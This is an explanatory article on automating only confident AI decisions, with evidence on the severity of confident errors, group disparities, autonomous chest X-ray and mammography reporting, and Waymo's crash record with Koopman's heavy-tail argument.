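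The harm was concentrated in particular questions, though. On the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models chose a dangerous option. The test is small, and multiple-choice questions leave out the consequences of errors in a clinic. But it compares severity with confidence directly, and its results give little support to the idea that the worst errors are concentrated among the least confident answers.

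Stronger models may be less confident in their worst errors. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built 4,041 conversations between patients and triage staff from emergency department records and had models predict how urgent each case was. The most dangerous error is severe under-triage, which means sending an urgent patient to wait. Most of the models were at least as confident in these errors as in their correct predictions. The two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, were less confident in them. If that result holds elsewhere, automating only the confident cases would avoid some of the worst errors with those two models but not with the others.

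### A score aimed at dangerous errors

An ordinary confidence score can be the same whether a network's probability is split between two harmless diagnoses or between a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tried to separate these cases when grading diabetic eye disease. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections and sorted them into four grades, the two most severe of which require treatment. They tested on 7,948 of the photographs.

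Their network graded each photograph 30 times with randomly varied internal settings, which gave 30 probabilities for each grade. For grade *k*, they computed

*C*ₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ)

where μₖ is the average of those probabilities and σₖ² is their variance. Dividing by the average matters for rare grades. A grade with an average probability of 1% can't have a variance much above 0.01 even if the 30 runs disagree as much as possible, so the raw variance would make serious doubt about it look trivial. The network then deferred the photographs with the highest *C*ₖ for either of the severe grades.

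The researchers looked at the severe cases the network kept and counted how many it had graded as not needing treatment.

| Score used for deferral | Severe cases missed, among those kept at 80% coverage | Average over all coverages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 43.9% | 63.9% |
| Entropy of the average probabilities | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Mutual information, a measure of disagreement between runs | 33.9% | 43.6% |
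| Highest *C*ₖ for a severe grade | 30.2% | 28.5% |

In the top row, the average over all coverages is much higher than the figure at 80%. Stricter thresholds must therefore have raised the miss rate among the severe cases that the network kept. The likely reason is that severe grades were rare, so the network seldom gave them a high probability even when it recognised them. As the threshold rose, the network deferred the severe cases it had graded correctly and kept those it had confidently mistaken for healthy or mild. (The number of missed patients can't increase this way, since a stricter threshold only removes cases. What rises is the share of misses among the severe cases left.)

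Targeting the severe grades cut the average by 34.7% relative to mutual information, but at 80% coverage the network still missed three in ten of the severe cases it kept. The advantage depended on how the researchers produced the varied runs. When they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the same score averaged 41.9%, hardly better than mutual information at 42.5%. The best score with dropout, at 19.7%, was a related one that measures how probability shifts between a safe grade and a severe one across runs. A hospital that wants to defer dangerous cases first can probably improve on ordinary confidence, but it can't assume that the best score for one network will be best for another.

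### Costs based on ambiguity

Some research reports the opposite of rising costs, finding that most errors have low costs. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave every example its own cost and calculated normalized excess cost, the total cost of the examples a model got wrong divided by the total cost of all examples. If every example has the same cost, this equals the error rate.

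| Task | Source of the cost | Error rate | Normalized excess cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | Votes of several people | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in photographs | Votes of several people | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from 130 mmHg | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | A language model's rating | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Artificial data | Distance from the boundary | 4.6% | 0.5% |

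On the toxic comments, the average cost of an error was about a third of the average cost of an example. When the researchers let the models abstain on their least confident answers, the normalized excess cost of the remaining answers generally fell on all five datasets. The least confident answers therefore still accounted for a disproportionate share of the harm, but that share was smaller than their share of the errors.

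Much of this follows from how Kang and Mussmann defined the severity of an error. An error on a comment counts as minor if annotators split six to four on whether the comment is toxic, and as serious if they all agree. Models tend to fail on the examples that divide people, so this definition almost guarantees that their errors will count as minor. The definition is reasonable for comment moderation, where a split vote may mean that either decision is defensible. It is also reasonable for blood pressure, since a patient at 131 is in much the same danger as one at 129.

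That definition would work poorly for the burned house. Two clerks may disagree about the claim because the file doesn't show who started the fire, but one answer is still right and the wrong one is still ruinous. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that agreement need not match importance, and warn that a case may look ambiguous because it concerns a marginalised group with few members among the annotators. They recommend using external costs where these exist. In fraud detection, for example, a missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction and a false alarm costs a fixed sum to investigate.

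### Unequal effects on groups

Harm can also be uneven across groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. They used five datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading cues, such as the background in a photo of a bird.

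On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

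Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the machine's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining below a threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the accuracy on what remains is

(1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the first centred on 1 and the second on −0.5. If the machine never abstains, it is right on 84% of the first group and 31% of the second. If it abstains on cases with margins between −1 and 1, its accuracy rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 18% in the second, because most of the second group's remaining cases are confident errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions meeting a condition on their shape, abstention raises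 accuracy in groups where it starts at 50% or more and lowers it in other groups.

One of their datasets, for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, connects these gaps to severity. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss fluid in patients with no tube or other device, and these are the patients who may still need treatment.

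Changing the training objective can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on the worst-served group, accuracy at full coverage became more similar across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-served group too. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and an insurer or hospital may not have that information.

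Later work examines who gets deferred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared two confidence scores on three image models without changing the models' answers. One score was the model's top class score, and the other was the gap between its top two class scores, which the paper calls the margin (Jones and colleagues use the term differently).

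With a target of 80% coverage on photographs of birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds, the gap score left the least-covered group 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points below overall coverage. The top score left it only 4.0 to 6.2 points below, but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the top score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model on that collection, adding random noise to the gap score made coverage at least as even as the top score did, with no more errors. So neither score was fairer everywhere, and sometimes a score spread deferrals more evenly only because it was less informative.

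How evenly models defer can also depend on how people are grouped. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender category, close to the 20% expected. By school year, abstention rose from 15–18% for the younger students to 22–29% for the older ones. The paper doesn't count this as unfair because it found that no group was deferred more than the difficulty of its cases would explain. It notes that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each age group.

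## Chest X-rays and breast screening

Software already makes some decisions in radiology that no person checks, and researchers have graded the harm its errors could do. Nearly all of these decisions are reports that an image is normal. Normal images take up much of a radiologist's day. Only 1% to 20% of preventive chest X-rays show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

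The software scores each image for how likely it is to show an abnormality. If the score falls below the hospital's threshold, the software files a normal report and no radiologist sees the image. Otherwise a radiologist reads it as before. The software never reports a disease by itself, so the only error it can make unchecked is to call an abnormal image normal.

Hospitals choose the threshold by its sensitivity, which is the share of abnormal images that score above it. They want sensitivity close to 100%, so they set the threshold very low, and many normal images also score above it. The share of normal images that score below the threshold, called specificity, determines how much work the software saves.

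### Two Danish studies of chest X-rays

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) collected one chest X-ray from each of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. The median age was 72. Two chest radiologists who couldn't see the AI's output judged 1,231 of the images remarkable, meaning they showed something worth reporting, and 730 unremarkable. A commercial AI tool scored each image for 85 possible findings. Its vendor rescaled those scores and used the highest as the image's overall score.

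The researchers examined three thresholds. The last two columns here follow from their counts.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable images automated | Remarkable images missed | Coverage | Error rate among automated reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | 1 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | 12 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | 24 | 20.9% | 5.9% |

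The error rate among newly automated reports rises steeply even at this low coverage. Loosening the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% sensitivity adds 176 automatic reports, of which 11 (6%) are wrong. Loosening it again to 98.0% adds only 53, of which 12 (23%) are wrong. This second change would spare radiologists 41 normal images but miss 12 more abnormalities.

Plesner and colleagues compared the AI's errors with those in the hospital radiologists' original reports. The radiologists had called 158 of the remarkable images unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers then loosened the AI's threshold until it had the same sensitivity. One chest radiologist graded every missed image without knowing whether the AI or the original radiologist had missed it. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, defines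 three grades of miss. A miss was critical if the chest radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked the patient's file to see whether someone had already acted, or stated explicitly that the patient needed more imaging. It was clinically significant if the finding called for some other action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but called for no action.

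| Grade of miss | AI at 87.2% sensitivity | Radiology reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

The percentages are shares of the 1,231 remarkable images. The AI and the radiologists made the same number of errors, but the AI made nearly twice as many critical ones, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap (*p* = 0.01). The differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. In the RSNA release, Plesner attributed the gap to the AI not considering the patient's clinical situation, as radiologists do when they interpret an image. He concluded that software issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist, or the standard of care will fall. At 95.4% sensitivity, the AI's rate of critical misses fell to 1.1%, the same as the radiologists'.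 All three thresholds in the first table are stricter than that.

In these counts, the AI's most confident errors were, if anything, more severe than its doubtful ones, although with so few critical cases the difference may be chance. At the strictest threshold the AI missed one image, a critical one showing a faint rib fracture that the original report had also missed. At 95.4% sensitivity it missed about 57 images, of which 14, or one in four, were critical. Lowering sensitivity to 87.2% added about 101 misses, of which 13, or one in eight, were critical.

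The risk per automated image still rose as coverage increased. At the strictest threshold, one automatic report in 180 contained a critical miss. The 53 reports added as sensitivity fell from 99.0% to 98.0% contained at least two critical misses. One was a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and the original report included a referral for a CT scan. The other was a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein, which was not flagged in the original report.

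An earlier and more widely cited comparison, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), makes the AI look much better than radiologists. Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a tool on 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, identifies the tool as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The tool flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the hospitals' reports noted an abnormality in 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. But the tool cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8% of all images.

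The 72.3% figure probably overstates how much radiologists overlook. A radiologist writing to a doctor who knows the patient may leave out an old scar, and a comparison based on the report's text would count that as a miss. In the 2024 study, 100 of the 158 findings missing from reports needed no action.

### Sensitivity and the error rate among automatic reports

A sensitivity of 99% doesn't mean that 99% of automatic reports are right. If π is the share of images that are abnormal, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity, the error rate among automatic reports is

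π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)*q*]

*Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* tested a different tool on 14,057 outpatients, who were younger and much healthier than the Danish patients. Sensitivity was nearly the same in all three studies.

| Patients | Abnormal images | Sensitivity | Coverage | Error rate among automated reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,529 in Denmark | 71.9% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
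| 1,961 in Denmark | 62.8% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 14,057 outpatients | 29.3% | 98.9% | 20.9% | 1.5% |

Part of the fivefold difference comes from how ill the patients were, and part from how each study defined normal. The first study accepted only images with no abnormality, so some of its ten misses may have been trivial. The second allowed certain minor findings, and the outpatient study allowed anything that didn't need action. Among the outpatients, the tool missed significant findings in 0.06% of cases and missed no critical ones. A hospital that copies another's threshold can't assume it will get the same error rate, and it needs to check how "normal" is defined in its own software.

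The saving in work also varies. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* puts it at 15% of chest X-ray reporting in the hospitals it studied and 8% to 17% in earlier studies. Chest X-ray tools therefore handle only cases at the confident end of the ranking, far from full coverage. All their unchecked errors are confident errors, and their record is little guide to how they would perform on the cases they leave to people.

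### Decision referral in mammography

Research on breast screening has tested higher automation coverage. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes screening in Germany and many other countries, where two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and doubtful cases may be settled at a conference. A programme can therefore automate one of the two readings and still have a person look at every image.

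*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes decision referral, a screening design with two thresholds. The AI scores each examination from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. It labels examinations below the lower threshold normal and refers the rest to a radiologist. If the radiologist judges an examination above the upper threshold harmless, the AI issues a warning. This "safety net" is meant to catch cancers that a tired or hurried radiologist overlooks.

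The researchers simulated the design on past examinations from German screening centres, assuming that radiologists would accept every normal label and every warning. This table gives results for two centres whose images were not in the AI's training data. In the three middle rows, the upper threshold stays the same, while the lower one changes so that the AI labels more examinations normal.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly labelled normal by the AI |
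| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI and radiologist, strict lower threshold | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| AI and radiologist, middle threshold | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| AI and radiologist, loose lower threshold | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |

At full coverage, the AI had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist, but it improved on the radiologist's results when it decided only the examinations it was sure about. As it took over more of the normal examinations, the gain in sensitivity shrank and then disappeared. The combination that Leibig and colleagues chose as their main example used a more active safety net and found 89.8% of cancers at 63.0% automation.

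*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) found a sharper concentration of errors on 917 images of single cells from cervical smears. The averaged output of two models had no errors on the most confident 72.8% of images, so all 14 of the abnormal cells it missed were in the remaining 27.2%. The confidence scores of the better model alone separated errors from correct answers less well, but at full coverage that model missed fewer abnormal cells (10).

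The mammography simulation included only cancers that screening had found, so it couldn't show what happens to cancers that both radiologists missed, a gap that matters for severe errors. Its sensitivities are shares of the cancers that double reading detected, not of all the cancers present. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the AI, funded the study.

### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening examination found nothing and before the next is due. Screening programmes count these cancers to judge whether they are missing disease that matters, since a tumour that appears within two years may be growing fast.

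The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

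| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher than without AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, just within that limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* reports a 44% reduction in reading. The trial is good evidence that a programme can drop the second reading of lower-risk examinations. It didn't test dropping both readings, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

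Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study that did test that, on 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Examinations that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

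A programme can detect more cancers overall and still have some serious misses among the examinations nobody reads. Radiologists working with AI support may find extra cancers in the third of examinations they still read, and these could outnumber any missed in the other two thirds. The women whose cancers were missed would not benefit from the higher detection rate. To measure the harm to them, a programme would have to count interval cancers separately among women whose examinations nobody read.

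Even that count would be rough, because many interval cancers aren't reader errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 68.9% of cases, even in hindsight, which leaves 31.1% as possible misses. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers in screening with a layered form of mammography. Radiologists classed only 17% as clear misses and found slight but significant signs in another 22%.

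This dilution makes it harder to detect a real increase in misses. If 31% of the interval cancers in MASAI's group without AI were visible misses, that group had about 0.55 visible misses per 1,000 women. The trial's 20% margin allowed interval cancers to increase by 0.35 per 1,000, so visible misses could have grown by almost two thirds without exceeding it. The interval cancer rate fell in the trial, but a programme that leaves images unread would need a narrower margin or a review of the mammograms behind its interval cancers.

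### Products in use in 2026

ChestLink received European certification for autonomous analysis of chest X-rays in 2022, the first product to do so, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes a system that signs off normal studies without a radiologist and adds the rest to the radiologists' worklist in order of priority, with suspected findings marked. Sectra recommends it for hospitals that already run a semi-autonomous version. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* announced a Norwegian pilot in June 2025.

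Vara received European certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal breast screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The certification permits sale in 32 countries, but it doesn't show how many clinics use the product without a reader, and national rules may still forbid that. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that radiation regulations in the United Kingdom require a human operator to sign the report.

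Some clinics let doctors act on the AI's answer before a radiologist has confirmed it. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a public clinic in Singapore that has done this since January 2025. If the AI classes a chest X-ray as normal, the doctor may treat the patient accordingly, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. If the AI is wrong, the patient could be harmed before anyone can catch the error, which usually takes about a day.

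American regulators have recently granted breakthrough device designation to report-drafting software from two competitors, Aidoc and Harrison.ai. Aidoc's tool drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), and Harrison.ai announced its designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up review of a device but does not authorise its sale. England is starting a three-year trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

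### The dispute over unread images

Supporters of autonomous reporting point first to delays. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of radiologists and an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. If software reported normal X-rays automatically, radiologists could get to the abnormal ones sooner. Comparing only the number of misses leaves out this benefit, which may be large where patients wait weeks and negligible where a radiologist reads every image the same day.

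Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a bolder case in a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, he argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so interpreting them no longer takes a medical degree and AI can do it alone. If other tests provide the diagnosis, a missed finding on the X-ray does less harm. The tumour in the Danish study is evidence against this, because the X-ray report led to the patient's CT scan.

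In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) objects to radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork while they keep reading the images themselves, because cancers get missed in the reading. Blackstone relies on MASAI, which supports having AI read first but not alone.

Jha's opponent, Warren Gefter, also of Pennsylvania, argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to work alone. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, agreed that AI wasn't ready. She compared four models that write reports and found invented or unsupported statements in 5% to 55% of their reports, depending on the model. Such errors matter for drafting software, but a tool that can only file a standard normal report can't invent an earlier scan. Hong's other objections, that AI still struggles with some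 rare and subtle findings and that no law settles who is responsible when it misses one, do apply to such a tool.

A normal report can also mislead when the image really is normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing. A radiologist who has read the referral can recommend the scan, but software that scores only the image can't. Studies that count missed findings would not record this failure.

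The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, published in September 2026, concludes that the evidence supports using AI in breast screening as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. The Spanish results weaken that conclusion somewhat for low-risk examinations. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the Spanish researchers still want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme adopts the design.

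Monitoring is harder when no radiologist reads the image, because hospitals normally find errors by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the images the AI has called normal, which would also keep them in practice at recognising normal images. They don't think hospitals can rely on staff to report harm, since staff report few incidents involving medical devices. The random selection would have to be large to give a useful estimate of how often critical misses happen, since they made up only one in 180 automatic reports at the strictest Danish threshold.

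## Driverless taxis and rare situations

A driverless taxi has to respond within seconds, even if only by stopping in the road, whereas radiology software can leave a doubtful X-ray for someone to read later. Waymo runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars do nearly all of the driving themselves and can contact a remote worker in unusual situations, so coverage here is roughly the share of driving that the software does without help. Waymo also limits coverage by keeping its cars off certain roads and out of certain weather.

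Waymo's fleet had nearly 4,000 cars in August 2026, up from about 700 early in 2025, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, reprinted from the New York Times. A situation that one car would meet once in a century occurs about every nine days in a fleet of that size.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compared two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion test miles and fix whatever goes wrong. The cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

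| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | all of them, about ten times each | about 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | with luck, none are left | 1.01 million |

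With 100,000 kinds of rare situation, the developers fix about ten times as many problems as they do with 100 kinds, but the fixes hardly make the car safer. They have removed 1% of the kinds, so the other 99% still produce a surprise about every 1.01 million miles, compared with every 1 million miles before.

The same result follows from a general formula if surprises arrive at random. Suppose there are *N* kinds of surprise and each turns up once every *M* miles on average. After *T* test miles, the chance that a particular kind has not turned up is e^(−*T*/*M*). If the developers fix every kind they have seen, the average distance between surprises grows from *M*/*N* to (*M*/*N*)·e^(*T*/*M*). Take a car that starts with one surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. With 100 kinds, *T*/*M* is 10 and the distance grows to about 22 billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, *T*/*M*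 is 0.01 and the distance grows by 1%. Doubling it would then take 69 billion test miles, about 255 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had gone by June 2026.

Engineers call the second case a heavy tail, meaning a distribution with so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Koopman didn't show that real roads are like this. His slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the arithmetic shows only how much depends on the answer. (Repeats among the surprises give a clue, since a tester who keeps meeting new ones has probably seen only a small share.)

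The example also treats every kind of surprise as equally common. On real roads, a few kinds probably account for many of the surprises, so early testing would bring large gains and later testing smaller ones. The example further assumes that each fix works, cures only the kind of surprise that prompted it and breaks nothing else. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that the company wants its software to handle unusual situations whether or not it has seen them before. Koopman's second case is too pessimistic if a fix for one kind of surprise also cures a thousand related kinds, but too optimistic if fixes fail or introduce new faults.

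The arithmetic does not imply that rare surprises are more harmful than common ones. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* addresses severity separately, using a comparison with a lottery. Someone who studied a million lottery tickets would probably find no grand prize, and so would learn nothing about the outcome that matters most to players. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, so a large set of driving data can contain very few examples of what leads to them.

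### Why a car may not request help

A heavy tail of rare situations would matter much less if cars could detect the ones they weren't prepared for. A car could then slow down, stop or call a person without having a specific response ready. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, therefore concludes that self-driving cars will need some way to detect surprises.

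Koopman's later essay illustrates the difficulty with the example of a system that has learned about road surfaces from dry roads and wet roads. A damp road is somewhere between the two, and the system may treat it as completely dry or completely wet. A frozen or flooded road is far outside both groups, so the system has no basis in its training data for a response.

As with an unfamiliar insurance claim, the system may still report high confidence. If it can choose only between "dry" and "wet", the two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so ice that looks more like dry asphalt than like a puddle could be rated 99% dry. The score only compares the known labels with each other. Developers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but it has to measure the feature that makes the situation different.

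A rare situation is especially hard to detect when everything in the scene is familiar. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so a test for unknown objects would not flag the scene.

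Koopman defines an "edge case" as anything under-represented in the training data, however common on the road. His team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told the New York Times that festivals and marathons are edge cases for the cars even though they are normal weekend events in a big city.

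Such situations can therefore produce confident errors, in which the car never contacts a remote worker. Koopman considers knowing when to ask for help a huge technical challenge that remains far from solved. (When cars do ask, there have to be enough people to answer, which was a separate problem in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.)

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes data comparing its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts here are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

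| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on three crashes, two in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Phoenix, so chance could have changed the result noticeably. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the true reduction between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get one in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

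Waymo's crashes also appear to be milder. About 1.6% of its injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine's remaining errors are generally its worst, although crashes are a poor measure of a machine's errors.

The newsletter Understanding AI examined the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag. In 24 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, and in seven more, a vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind. Of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake, 37 seemed to be mostly or entirely someone else's fault. Of the other four crashes, one happened when a wheel came off a car and three when passengers opened doors into passing bicycles or scooters.

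The breakdown in Waymo's own data fits this account. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% below the benchmark of 404. There were 88 rear-end crashes, only 48% below the benchmark of 169, and better software can do less about an inattentive driver behind the car. The totals therefore include many crashes caused by other people's mistakes, and leave out any mistake by a Waymo that didn't cause a crash.

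### The human benchmark and its critics

Waymo's benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road that the company uses, excluding freeways. Because downtown streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs, the benchmark gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile because an average human crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look safer than they are. It also adjusts for human injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, which make up 32% of the total by a national estimate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting of serious crashes or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons may understate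 its advantage.

Understanding AI notes that experts have found the method credible, but recommends scepticism whenever a company reports on its own product. One reasonable objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and drivers of old cars, while a passenger might prefer to know how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody has the mileage data for that comparison, but cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, over 25 million miles, that does account for the age of the cars. Compared with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury.

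The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, even though crash rates are higher late at night. A more serious problem, which Koopman raises in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, is that most of the miles in Waymo's record were driven by older versions of its software, so they may be weak evidence of how safely the current version drives.

The benchmark's main limitation for studying the worst errors is that Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that seriously injures one person counts the same as one that kills five. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and where some of Waymo's most persistent problems have occurred.

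### School buses and flooded roads

American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles whose software sometimes let them drive on too early after stopping or slowing for a school bus. The software had a feature meant to keep the vehicles from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a vehicle was in the bus's way and moved it.

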